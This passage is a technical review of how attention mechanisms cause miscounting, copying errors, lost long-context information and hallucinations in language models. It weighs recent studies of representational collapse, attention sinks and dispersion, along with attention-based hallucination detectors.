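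Dai and Fan also replaced the representations of the last 8 to 12 items in one list with those from another. In three of the models, the answer often continued from the other list's count. In gpt-oss-20b, it did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases. These models therefore appear to keep a running count in the items' representations rather than depending only on the proportions in a final softmax.

The wrong answers are also hard to reconcile with merged representations. A model that could not distinguish 217 items from 218 could not reliably get the last digit right. Yet when Gemini 3.7 Flash went beyond its limit, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, and in a separate test it still got the last digit right at every length tried. However, the model reasons before it answers, so it could have made these errors in its written reasoning.

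One can test whether collapse caused a particular miscount by running the failing prompt with *n* and *n* + 1 items in the deployed model, at its normal precision, and comparing the final-token representations. If they differ, exact collapse was not the cause, and the next step would be to find out whether the model can use the difference.

### When repeated words turn into attention sinks

A model asked to repeat a word sometimes drifts into unrelated text, which can include passages memorised from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the circuit in which an early feed-forward neuron turns the first token into an attention sink. In Llama 2 7B, heads in the first layer favour tokens other than the current one. The first token has only itself to attend to, which gives it a distinctive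 attention output that the neuron responds to.

When one word repeats many times in a row, each later copy gets the same value from attending to the other copies as from attending to itself. The later copies therefore resemble a first token, which can attend only to itself, so the neuron fires for them too and they become attention sinks. This happened after about 450 repeats in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

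A form of representational collapse is part of this process. Yona and colleagues prove that as a word repeats, its representation approaches the one it would have as the only token in the input. To test whether the neuron's response causes the failure, they fixed the neuron at all later positions to its value for the second token. In their examples, the altered models kept repeating the word instead of drifting. Across three models and five benchmarks, scores changed by −1.83 to +0.97 points.

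This is stronger causal evidence than the 2024 experiments. The change does not restore information about the length of the run, so losing that information did not cause the models to drift. But the researchers showed examples without measuring how often the repair works. Some words did not create sinks in Llama 2 even after many repeats, and the details of the first layer were specific to that model. The circuit is also unlikely to explain most counting errors, which begin at far fewer repeats.

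### Tokenisation and finding the right position

Tokenisation affects which inputs contain repeated tokens. Guo and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's tokenisers turns a run of 300 *b*'s into 75 tokens of four letters each. To count the letters, the model has to combine the number of tokens with the number of letters in each. Adding a letter to the run can change the last token rather than add another copy of it, and the collapse theorem does not cover two inputs that differ in this way.

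But copying errors persist when researchers control for tokenisation. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, chose pairs of symbols that each model's tokeniser kept separate. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro still made errors when copying strings of these symbols, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer strings. In another test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols to make a string of 1,000, then flipped some symbols at random. The more blocks remained intact, the less accurately the models copied the string.

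Wen and colleagues explain this by how models find their place. To copy the 200th symbol, a model could work out that it needs position 200, or it could search the original for the last few symbols it wrote and copy what comes next. The second method works well on ordinary text, but in a repetitive string the same few symbols occur in many places. In a small model they trained, the last attention head sometimes attended to nearby wrong positions at regular intervals. The model then read from the wrong place, which can happen even if every token representation is distinct.

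They also prove that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy correctly up to a length that depends on the size of its weights. So the architecture does not make these errors inevitable, although training may favour the easier method.

Guo and colleagues tested the role of position by training models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Standard encodings change the attention scores but leave the values of identical letters the same. The researchers instead rotated the value vectors by an amount that depended on position, so that attention could also pass on how far away a token was. The figures below give the share of strings that the models copied perfectly near the maximum training length:

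| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| RoPE | 0.972 | 0.809 | 0.257 |
| ALiBi (a penalty for distance) | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.122 |
| Rotated values | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The models with rotated values had two layers, while the others had six, and they simulated 8-bit rounding in their linear layers. Errors on repeated text can therefore be avoided even with softmax and low precision. The position code in the models with rotated values repeats every 5,005 tokens, and their accuracy on random strings fell to 0.0035 at 5,008 letters, which is strong evidence that they used the code.

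This experiment shows that better information about position can fix copying, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Rotating the values makes identical letters contribute different vectors, which removes a condition for collapse and also makes the right place easier to find. Measuring how far apart the representations were in the models that failed would help separate the two explanations.

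### What recent models can do

Current models copy ordinary and random text very well. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models were nearly perfect on random letters but often failed on long runs of repeated letters at the same lengths, so length alone does not explain the errors. Some outputs were too long and others stopped early. Qwen3.5 also returned 112 empty answers, all on repetitive strings. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini at two reasoning settings each, and written reasoning did not remove the problem.

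Counting identical items remains difficult for language models. Dai and Fan tested 205 models and found a median limit of 50 items and a highest limit of 627. Near its limit, a typical model went from mostly right to mostly wrong when the list grew by about a tenth. The choice of symbols also mattered. One leading model counted up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Commas may keep representations distinct, as they did in Gemma, but they do not make long counts reliable.

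Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without written reasoning and found the same median limit, even though reasoning used 224 times as many output tokens in the median pair. They suggest that notes do not help much because all the items look the same, so a model that writes "50 so far" cannot tell which item was the fiftieth.

Reasoning helps much more when the items differ. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to judge which of two symbols was more common. Its accuracy quickly fell to chance without reasoning but was nearly perfect at every reasoning level. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports similar success at counting characters. With worked examples in the prompt and written reasoning, DeepSeek R1 32B had an average error of 0.03 on 200 English inputs and made no errors on 200 random ones.

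When models answer without reasoning, varied lists can be harder to count than uniform ones. When Dai and Fan mixed the items to count with distractors, six open models gave exact answers only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in uniform lists. If collapse alone caused the errors, varied lists should be easier, since varied tokens kept Gemma's representations apart for longer. However, the mixed task also requires the model to pick out the right items, so it doesn't test counting alone.

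A model can avoid counting by passing the list to a program, but it may first have to copy the list into the tool call. Dai and Fan tested this copying step in two models, and both copied lists exactly only up to a few hundred items.

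## Testing the explanation on lost context

A model that has read a long contract may answer a question about it as if the relevant clause were missing. The most direct explanation is attention dispersion. As the softmax spreads attention over more tokens, each gets less weight, until the clause contributes too little to affect the answer.

### How a relevant token loses its weight

Suppose a relevant token has score *s* and each of *N* competitors scores *D* lower. Its attention weight is

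$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N e^{s-D}} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-D}}$$

If the relevant token's lead stays at *D* = 5, its weight falls from 0.23 with *N* = 500 competitors to 0.015 with *N* = 10,000. To keep half the weight, the token would need a lead equal to the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 6.2 for 500 competitors and 9.2 for 10,000.

In practice, tokens' scores differ, and a few tokens that score close to the relevant one can take more weight from it than many irrelevant tokens. A token 1 point behind the relevant token takes as much weight as 55 tokens that are 5 points behind. A passage can therefore lose weight because the context contains many irrelevant tokens or because it contains similar passages, and long contexts often contain more of both.

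The general theorem of Veličković and colleagues, in which each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, requires the scores to stay within a fixed range. They also prove that a transformer's scores stay in such a range if its vocabulary is finite and the softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores, is above zero. A finite vocabulary confines the starting vectors to a bounded region. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map that region to another bounded one, and attention averages the value vectors, so its outputs are bounded too. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay within fixed bounds at every context length, so every head that attends to the whole context must eventually disperse as the context grows.

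For some heads, this point lies at a context length too long to matter. The widest range of scores among Gemma 7B's heads was 32.7, which would allow a weight of one half on a single token in a context of over 100 trillion tokens.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature when attention was diffuse raised accuracy by at most 3.9 percentage points. A temperature of zero would give all the weight to the item with the highest score, but they warn that this may be the wrong item in larger sets.

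### When dispersion also makes tokens alike

If only the final token's attention disperses, the model may lose information from a passage while the other token representations stay as distinct as before. But if every token's attention disperses, each attention output approaches the same even average, and the tokens' representations become more alike.

In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) study this second case in untrained models and call it rank collapse in width, where width means the number of tokens. They assume random weights and input token vectors that are perpendicular and equally long. The attention matrix is then a matrix that averages all tokens equally, plus a random remainder. As the number of tokens *T* grows, its largest singular value approaches 1 and its second largest shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the second largest is ten times smaller at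 10,000 tokens than at 100.

They conclude that the tokens converge on a single point within one layer, but their measure does not establish this. They take the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, of the product of the token matrix with its own transpose. This raises the token matrix's singular values to the fourth power. Suppose the matrix for 1,000 tokens of equal length has one singular value of 32, along the tokens' average, and 999 of 1. The tokens' average cosine similarity is about 0.5, so they are easy to tell apart, yet this stable rank is 1.001. The theorem shows only that one shared direction comes to dominate.

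Subtracting 1/*T* from every attention weight removes this direction, and the stable rank then grows in proportion to *T*. Nait Saada and colleagues also found the collapse in untrained models from the BERT family. Their theory does not cover training, though, when a model learns to give relevant tokens high scores.

One remedy for dispersion is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the number of tokens *n*. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, ask how fast the factor should grow. In their simplest model, every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ, and the query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged. With a factor of γ log *n*, each token's score for itself is higher than its score for any other token by γ(1 − ρ) log *n*. Using this as *D* in the formula above gives the weight each token places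 on itself:

$$w \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1-\gamma(1-\rho)}}$$

If γ(1 − ρ) is below 1, this weight goes to zero as *n* grows, attention becomes uniform, and without a skip connection all the tokens point the same way after one layer. If γ(1 − ρ) is above 1, each token ends up attending only to itself, and attention carries no information between tokens. At exactly 1, half of each token's attention weight is on itself. With ρ = 0.5 this happens at γ = 2, and one layer then raises the similarity from 0.5 to 0.8. When similarities vary between pairs, each token can also attend to a small group of the most similar tokens over some range of γ.

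The Qwen models already use a factor proportional to log *n*. Giorlandino and Goldt's threshold grows with the square root of log *n*, but they treat the scores as random, and the highest of *n* random scores also grows roughly with the square root of log *n*. Multiplying the two gives log *n*, so the results are compatible: in both theories, the leading score needs an advantage of order log *n*. Chen and colleagues tested their prediction only on artificial tokens passing through a single layer.

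### Finding one document among 10,000

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of dispersion as an explanation for lost context. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to read a collection of documents and a question, then output the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. They trained this model, called BlockSearch, on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000. The largest collection from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, had about 950,000 tokens. For each of 400 questions, the full collection held a correct document and 24 similar but wrong ones.

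The design rules out two other explanations, oversmoothing of the documents and distance from the question. The tokens of each document attend only to that document, while the question attends to everything, so adding documents can't make the tokens of the right document more like the others. Position numbers restart with each document, so adding documents also doesn't move the right one further from the question.

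The researchers compared BlockSearch with a dense retriever, which turns the question and each document into a single vector and picks the document whose vector is closest. They trained it from the same base model on the same data. They also tested Google's Gemini-3-flash without any special training. The table gives the percentage of MS MARCO questions for which each system's first choice was right, and the right document's share of the attention output in layer 19 of BlockSearch:

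| Documents | BlockSearch | Dense retriever | Gemini-3-flash | Right document's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.01 |

Layer 19 is where BlockSearch settles on the first digit of its answer. An attention output is a sum of contributions from all the tokens, so the researchers could split it into the part from the right document and the part from everything else. The share is the length of the first part divided by the length of the whole output. It fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the whole output shrank by only 36%. The layer still added a large vector, but the vector now came mostly from the wrong documents. The share from their content rose from 0.28 to 0.87. The opening token that all the documents have in common,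 which many heads use as a sink, rose only from 0.21 to 0.35. (Shares can add up to more than 1 because the parts point in different directions.)

Some heads still ranked the right document first when the model failed to name it. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked it first for 33% of the questions, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly. With 10,000, the figures were 8% and 0.2%. The formula explains how this can happen, since a document can have the highest score in a head and still receive little weight. But counting a match in any one of the 16 heads is generous, because a later layer would also need to pick out that head.

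The attention outputs for different questions also became more alike, and their typical cosine similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.90. This resembles representational collapse, in which different inputs produce similar vectors. Here it happens because the output for every question is nearly the same average of the collection. The collapse was incomplete, since the model still gave 78 different codes for 100 questions on the largest collection.

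Gollapudi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained BlockSearch from another small model, SmolLM2-360M. The right document's share fell from 0.64 to zero, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to zero.

### How much of the loss is dispersion

The larger number of documents accounts for less than half of the fall in attention to the right document. In the six heads of layer 19 that carry most of the retrieval signal, that document's median weight fell from 0.82 to 0.002. A collection 20 times larger would by itself divide the odds by 20, leaving a weight of about 0.19. That accounts for 3.00 of the total drop of 7.94 in log-odds. The rest came from a fall in the right document's score relative to the others.

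The document's own keys hardly changed, so the change must have come from the query. The question's tokens attend to the whole collection in every earlier layer, and dispersion in those layers may have damaged the query before layer 19. To test this, one could insert the layer-19 query from the run with 500 documents into the run with 10,000.

The larger collections were also harder because the number of similar documents per question grew faster than the collection itself. The smaller collections contained the right documents for all 400 questions, plus a random selection of the rest. On average, a collection of 500 therefore included only about 0.25 of a question's 24 similar documents, while a collection of 1,000 included 1.5 and the full 10,000 included all 24.

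The dense retriever searches without a softmax over the collection, so its attention cannot disperse there, yet its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as the collection grew. Up to 1,000 documents, it did no better than BlockSearch. Dispersion is therefore not needed to explain BlockSearch's drop from 95.8% to 75.2% over that range, even though its weight on the right document almost halved. Beyond 1,000 documents, BlockSearch did worse than the retriever, and dispersion could explain that gap. The gap was much wider on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. With 10,000 documents, the retriever scored 79.5% on it and BlockSearch scored 0.5%.

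Gemini-3-flash, a much stronger model, also has trouble with the same task, but its results don't show why. Its accuracy stayed within four points of the dense retriever's at every size, so similar documents could account for nearly all of the decline. Gollapudi and colleagues could not measure the model's attention weights.

The best evidence for dispersion comes from the repairs. One was log-length scaling, which multiplies the scores by a learned number times the logarithm of the number of documents. Another was routing, which ranks the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and lets later layers attend only to the top 256. A third added a learned sink to the softmax. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on the largest collections, which had 10,000 documents for MS MARCO and HotpotQA and 8,607 for Natural Questions, a set of search queries:

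| Model | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| With a learned sink | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| With log-length scaling | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| With routing | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| With scaling and routing | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Dense retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

Scaling and routing both target dispersion, and together they closed most of the gap to the dense retriever. The sink could do little because it reduces every document's weight by the same factor, which leaves the relative weights of right and wrong documents unchanged. The researchers used the sink only in training, but turning it on during the test made almost no difference.

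The attention weights also fit. With log-length scaling, the right document's median weight among 10,000 documents was about 0.02, and the model answered 16.5% of the MS MARCO questions correctly. The unmodified model gave the right document almost the same weight among 5,000 documents and answered 18.8% correctly.

Routing also shows that the explanation has limits. On MS MARCO, routing kept the right document among its 256 for 96% of the questions, but the model named that document for only 19%. Without routing, the model had answered 96% of questions correctly from 500 mostly unrelated documents. The number of documents in the later layers can't explain this difference. The model may have had trouble telling similar documents apart, or the query may already have been damaged before layer 16.

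The repairs also helped with a different kind of question. In the LIMIT benchmark, the model has to search thousands of short biographies for a person who likes a particular thing. With 10,000 biographies, the model with both scaling and routing scored 13.5%, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever and 0.1% for the unmodified model.

### Information in the middle of a context

Language models often make less use of information in the middle of a long input than at either end, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Devil is in the Spectrum* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Dispersion doesn't predict this, because the formula doesn't include a token's position. Over-squashing might predict it, because some positions have more paths to the final token than others.

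With a causal mask and *L* layers, a token *k* places before the last one has

$$\binom{k+L-1}{L-1}$$

paths to the final representation. In a three-layer model reading 1,000 tokens, the first token has 500,500 paths, one halfway through has about 125,000, and the last has one. If the number of paths were all that mattered, recall would be best at the beginning and worst at the end. Path counting can therefore explain why the beginning does better than the middle, but not why the end does too.

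The advantage of the end could come from a learned preference for recent tokens. In ordinary text, the next word usually depends most on the words just before it, so training rewards attention to nearby tokens, and some position encodings favour them as well. This preference combined with path counts would produce a dip in the middle. But training data could produce the same dip without path counts, for example if most training prompts have instructions at the beginning and a question at the end.

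Training the same architecture on different data would help separate these accounts, because the path counts would stay the same. The new data could place the needed passage equally often at every position. If the dip then disappeared, the original data would have been its main cause. A remaining advantage for early passages would support path counting, especially if early tokens also had more influence on the final token in the untrained model.

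Other experiments show that training and position encoding can matter a great deal. In an early version of BlockSearch, the document codes ran in order from the beginning of the collection. With 5,000 MS MARCO documents, the chance that the right document was among the model's top five choices was 7.8%. Using random codes during training raised it to 29.2%, with the same architecture and number of competing documents. When Qiu and colleagues stretched the position encoding of a standard model, its score at 32,000 tokens fell by more than half, although the softmax contained as many tokens as before.

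Position is not necessary for losing context, however. BlockSearch lost the right document even though every document used the same range of position numbers.

### Failures with retrieval intact

Some long-context errors occur in models that can still retrieve what they need. Tao and colleagues report detailed results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on RULER, the long-input benchmark that Qiu and colleagues also used. These are the scores of the unmodified model, in per cent, on five of the 13 tasks:

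| Task | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single hidden item | 98.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding one item among many keys | 12.9 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Following a chain of variables | 32.3 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Listing the most frequent words | 63.0 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| Listing words that recur | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first two rows each show the hardest of three versions. At 32,000 tokens, the model found single items 92% to 100% of the time in all three versions of the first task, but it followed a chain of variables only 4.4% of the time. If each lookup succeeded 95% of the time, five in a row would still succeed 77% of the time, so errors in separate lookups would not add up to so large a difference. The model can retrieve a fact from this distance and still fail to use several together. Dispersion could still contribute, because statements about variables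 resemble one another more than a hidden item resembles the text around it.

In three of the other rows, the scores do not fall steadily with length. When the task was to find one item among many keys, the model scored lower at 8,000 tokens than at 32,000. Fine-tuning on inputs of 4,000 tokens raised its score at 8,000 tokens from 12.9% to 96.8%, so the softmax had not made the task impossible at that length. The fine-tuned model's score dropped to 62.9% at 32,000 tokens, a decline that dispersion could explain.

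For a particular failure, changing one property of the prompt at a time can separate these causes:

1. Replace the passages most like the relevant one with unrelated text of the same length. If the answer becomes correct, similar passages were probably the cause.
2. Remove unrelated text while keeping the similar passages. An improvement suggests dispersion, though a shorter prompt also changes the distances between tokens.
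3. Move the relevant passage without changing the length. An improvement points to position.
4. Ask the model to quote the passage. If it can do so and still answers wrongly, the problem lies in how it uses the information.

### Too much mixing or too little

Tao and colleagues place lost context within a broader theory of two opposite failures. In homogenisation collapse, attention mixes tokens so thoroughly that they become hard to distinguish. In isolation collapse, it mixes them too little, so information from distant tokens never arrives. A model that attends only to nearby tokens risks isolation collapse. The distinction is useful because either failure can make a model act as if a passage were missing from its input, but reducing mixing would make isolation collapse worse.

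The theory describes how a layer mixes tokens by a matrix whose singular values $\sigma_i$ are rescaled so that the largest is 1. The spectral gap γ is $1-\sigma_2$, and a large gap means strong mixing. The other quantity is

$$R = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 = 1 + (1-\gamma)^2 + \sum_{i \ge 3}\sigma_i^2$$

The paper calls *R* the effective rank, but *R* is the stable rank. In complete homogenisation, every token takes the same average, so γ and *R* are both 1. In complete isolation, each token keeps only its own content, so γ is 0 and *R* equals the number of tokens.

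Tao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between mixing and capacity, but an intermediate gap γ still allows a large *R*. No later singular value can exceed $\sigma_2$, so for *N* tokens *R* can be as large as 1 + (*N* − 1)(1 − γ)². With 1,000 tokens and a gap of 0.5, that upper limit is about 251.

Their treatment of attention sinks is less convincing. They class sinks as homogenisation because an attention matrix in which every token attends to the first one has rank one. But a sink whose value vector is close to zero leaves the tokens as distinct as they were.

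Their repair, the topologically regularised side-path, adds a third term to each attention layer:

$$X_{\text{out}} = X + \text{Attn}(X) + g\,\text{triBox}(X)$$

The triBox operation replaces each token representation with a fixed weighted average of that token and those just before it. It applies a moving average twice, so the weights rise and then fall in a triangle. The window doubles with each layer, so early layers mix close neighbours and late layers reach far back. *g* depends only on the layer and the length of the input. The side-path adds about 50 trainable parameters in total.

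Its mathematical guarantee is modest. If a layer's attention is a pure sink, the moving average covers two tokens, and *g* is 0.5, the theorem guarantees a stable rank of at least 1.09 for long inputs, barely above the value of 1 for complete homogenisation.

The experimental results are stronger. Tao and colleagues trained models with 109 million parameters on 1,000-token inputs, using a version of the NoLiMa benchmark. Each question shares few words with the passage that answers it, so the model has to use a linking fact elsewhere in the text. All the models scored 100% at the training length of 1,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, the standard transformer scored 23.8%, a gated version 33.6%, and the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one softmax from another, 53.9%. The model with the side-path scored 83.2%, and its token representations also kept a higher stable rank as the inputs grew.

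These results show that the side-path helps small models handle inputs longer than those they trained on, but not that the higher rank is the reason. The side-path also lets information bypass the attention scores, which the model computes with a position encoding it has never used at such distances. That could explain the improvement regardless of rank. The tests that removed parts of the side-path measured general knowledge rather than long-context accuracy, so they don't show which explanation is right.

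The benefit was much smaller in a pretrained model. After fine-tuning on RULER inputs of 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B with the side-path averaged 60.4% at 32,000 tokens, compared with 57.5% for fine-tuning alone and 59.6% for the unmodified model. The side-path raised the fine-tuned model's score on chains of variables from 9.2% to 18.1%. But both fine-tuned versions scored only about 25% on retrieving several values for one key, where the unmodified model scored 80.6%.

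A more direct test of the theory would be to raise the stable rank without adding a new route between tokens, then check whether accuracy on long inputs improves by a similar amount.

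## Testing the explanation on confabulation

The collapse explanation of confabulation, which most papers call hallucination, is that attention stops carrying enough information from the input to the final token, so the model falls back on patterns learned in training. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suggested generally that "some form of bottleneck" disturbs the flow of information. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, propose more specifically that attention shifts from the input as a whole to a few sinks, and that the model's prior then dominates the answer.

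### Predictions for context and for memory

Suppose a prompt says that Marie Curie was born in 1867 and then asks for her year of birth, but the model answers 1871. The hypothesis predicts that little information from "1867" reached the final token, so the model guessed. If so, changing the year in the prompt should leave the answer unchanged, while restoring the missing information should correct it.

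Without the passage, the year has to come from the model's weights. Attention still has to bring "Marie Curie" and "born" together, and if it fails, the model might give a year that would suit any scientist of the period. In that case, replacing her name with another scientist's should barely change the answer. But if the model never learned the year, it would get the answer wrong even with perfect information about the question. Collapse cannot explain this second kind of error, so a detector that catches it must be responding to something other than collapse.

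### Detectors built from attention weights

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from detectors, which use numbers computed inside the model to predict whether an answer is false. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random false answer higher than a random true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, introduced one of the simplest, the attention score. It takes the logarithm of the determinant of each head's attention matrix, divides by the number of tokens *T*, and averages over the *H* heads in a layer. A causal mask makes the matrix triangular, with zeros above the diagonal, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The score is therefore

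$$\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log \alpha^{(h)}_{ii}$$

which is the average logarithm of the weight that each token places on itself. Sriramanan and colleagues did not derive it from a theory of collapse. They argued that a model that gives a false answer can often produce the true one on another attempt, so its internal states should be sensitive to the difference. They tested their methods on three collections of model answers: FAVA, SelfCheckGPT's data and RAGTruth.

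In 2025, Binkowski and colleagues built a detector called LapEigvals from the same matrices. They treat each attention matrix *A* as a graph and compute its Laplacian, *D* − *A*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix and each diagonal entry is the average attention that one token receives from itself and all later tokens. LapEigvals takes the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer and compresses them to 512 numbers with principal component analysis. It then classifies these with logistic regression, a simple method that learns a weight for each number from labelled examples.

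Those examples came from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 answering questions from six datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA, CoQA, SQuADv2, HaluEval and TruthfulQA). GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was false. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the attention score reached an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. A classifier trained on each head's log-determinant reached 0.84, and LapEigvals reached 0.89. Both the attention score and this classifier use the same self-attention weights, so most of the improvement came from learning which heads matter.

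SinkProbe, the detector in the 2026 paper by Binkowski and colleagues, drops the Laplacian. It gives each token a sink score, which is the average attention the token receives, and feeds the highest few scores from every head to a logistic regression. The researchers tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They kept five of the earlier datasets and replaced CoQA with two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and UMWP. A language model again labelled the answers, with some manual review.

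### Why the eigenvalues are simple

The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. Subtracting a triangular attention matrix from a diagonal one leaves a triangular matrix, so the Laplacian eigenvalue for token *i* is

$$\lambda_i = s_i - \alpha_{ii}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T}\alpha_{ui}$$

where $s_i$ is the sink score. Consider a head with three tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

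The first token receives weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.767. Subtracting its self-attention of 1 gives −0.233. The second receives 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2, and subtracting its self-attention of 0.3 gives −0.1. The third receives only its own 0.3, so subtracting its self-attention gives 0.

The strongest sink in this example has the lowest eigenvalue. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue cannot exceed zero, however much attention it receives. The largest eigenvalues, which LapEigvals keeps, belong mainly to tokens that receive more attention on average than they give themselves.

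The identity weakens the claim that these eigenvalues describe the global flow of information. Each one depends on a single column of a single attention matrix, and it ignores which tokens the attention comes from. Suppose a head processes an opening marker, the token "1867" and two more tokens, the last of which has to produce the answer. "1867" gives 0.7 of its attention to the marker and 0.3 to itself. Compare two patterns for the remaining tokens:

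| | Attention to marker | Attention to "1867" | Attention to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A, third token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pattern A, final token | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pattern B, third token | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pattern B, final token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The final token draws mostly on the year in pattern A and mostly on the marker in pattern B. But the Laplacian eigenvalues are −0.4, 0.033, −0.15 and 0 in both patterns, and the sink scores and log-determinants also match, so none of these detectors could show from this head whether the answer had reached the final token.

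Theorems that connect a graph's Laplacian eigenvalues to its bottlenecks don't support the claim, because they concern symmetric matrices, whose eigenvalues depend on the whole pattern of connections. A classifier that combines hundreds of heads can still detect patterns across the model, but it does so from many local averages. Binkowski and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the diagonal gives the eigenvalues, which saves computation. In 2026 they argued from this that the Laplacian method had always depended on sinks.

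### A spectrum that corrects for sinks

Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, use a spectrum that does not reduce to the diagonal. If $c_j$ is the total attention that token *j* receives, they compute the eigenvalues of

$$S_{jk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c_j c_k}}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\alpha_{ik}$$

Each entry measures how much the same tokens attend to both *j* and *k*. Dividing by the total attention stops a sink from dominating. The eigenvalues in this token-difference spectrum lie between 0 and 1. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to the average that all the outputs share. The second largest limits how much of the variation between tokens can remain after the attention step. For the three-token matrix above, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.22 and 0.13.

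Viganò and colleagues summarize the spectrum with a participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by *n* times the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1/*n*, when only the shared average remains, to 1. Suppose each of 100 tokens after the first gives 0.9 of its attention to the sink and 0.1 to itself. The ratio is then 0.59, because the outputs still differ in many directions. The same formula applied to the ordinary squared singular values of the attention matrix gives 0.01, as it would for a head that attended only to the sink. A strong sink therefore doesn't imply collapse, and the ordinary spectrum can't distinguish a strong sink from collapse.

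Their detector, SAUQ, picks one head from each layer in the middle third of the model. As the model writes, SAUQ updates a confidence score for each of these layers:

$$c_t = 0.2\,p_t + 0.8\,r_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here $c_t$ is the confidence after token *t*, $p_t$ is the probability the model gave that token, and $r_t$ is the participation ratio. A low ratio reduces the confidence carried over from earlier tokens. SAUQ needs no labelled examples.

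Viganò and colleagues report a prediction rejection ratio instead of AUROC. It measures how much the remaining answers improve when one discards the least certain ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. These are averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four question-answering sets and two summarisation sets:

| Method | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAUQ | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| The same formula with Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.33 | 0.41 |
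| Perplexity | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Average entropy of next-token probabilities | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Best method that compares ten sampled answers | 0.42 | 0.39 |

As the hypothesis predicts, SAUQ did best on summaries, where the model has to use information from the context. On TriviaQA, which tests memory, it scored 0.29, while the simple entropy measure scored 0.57. But SAUQ had no clear lead on CoQA, even though CoQA's questions are about passages.

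The token-difference spectrum also cannot distinguish pattern A from pattern B, because it does not depend on which token holds the answer or which token has to produce it. Viganò and colleagues add that a collapse in one head does not necessarily mean that the whole model has lost information.

### Detectors built from hidden states

Other detectors use the spectra of token representations, often called hidden states. Sriramanan and colleagues' hidden score is the log-determinant of the matrix of dot products between all pairs of these representations, divided by the number of tokens. The score rises when the representation vectors are longer or point in more varied directions.

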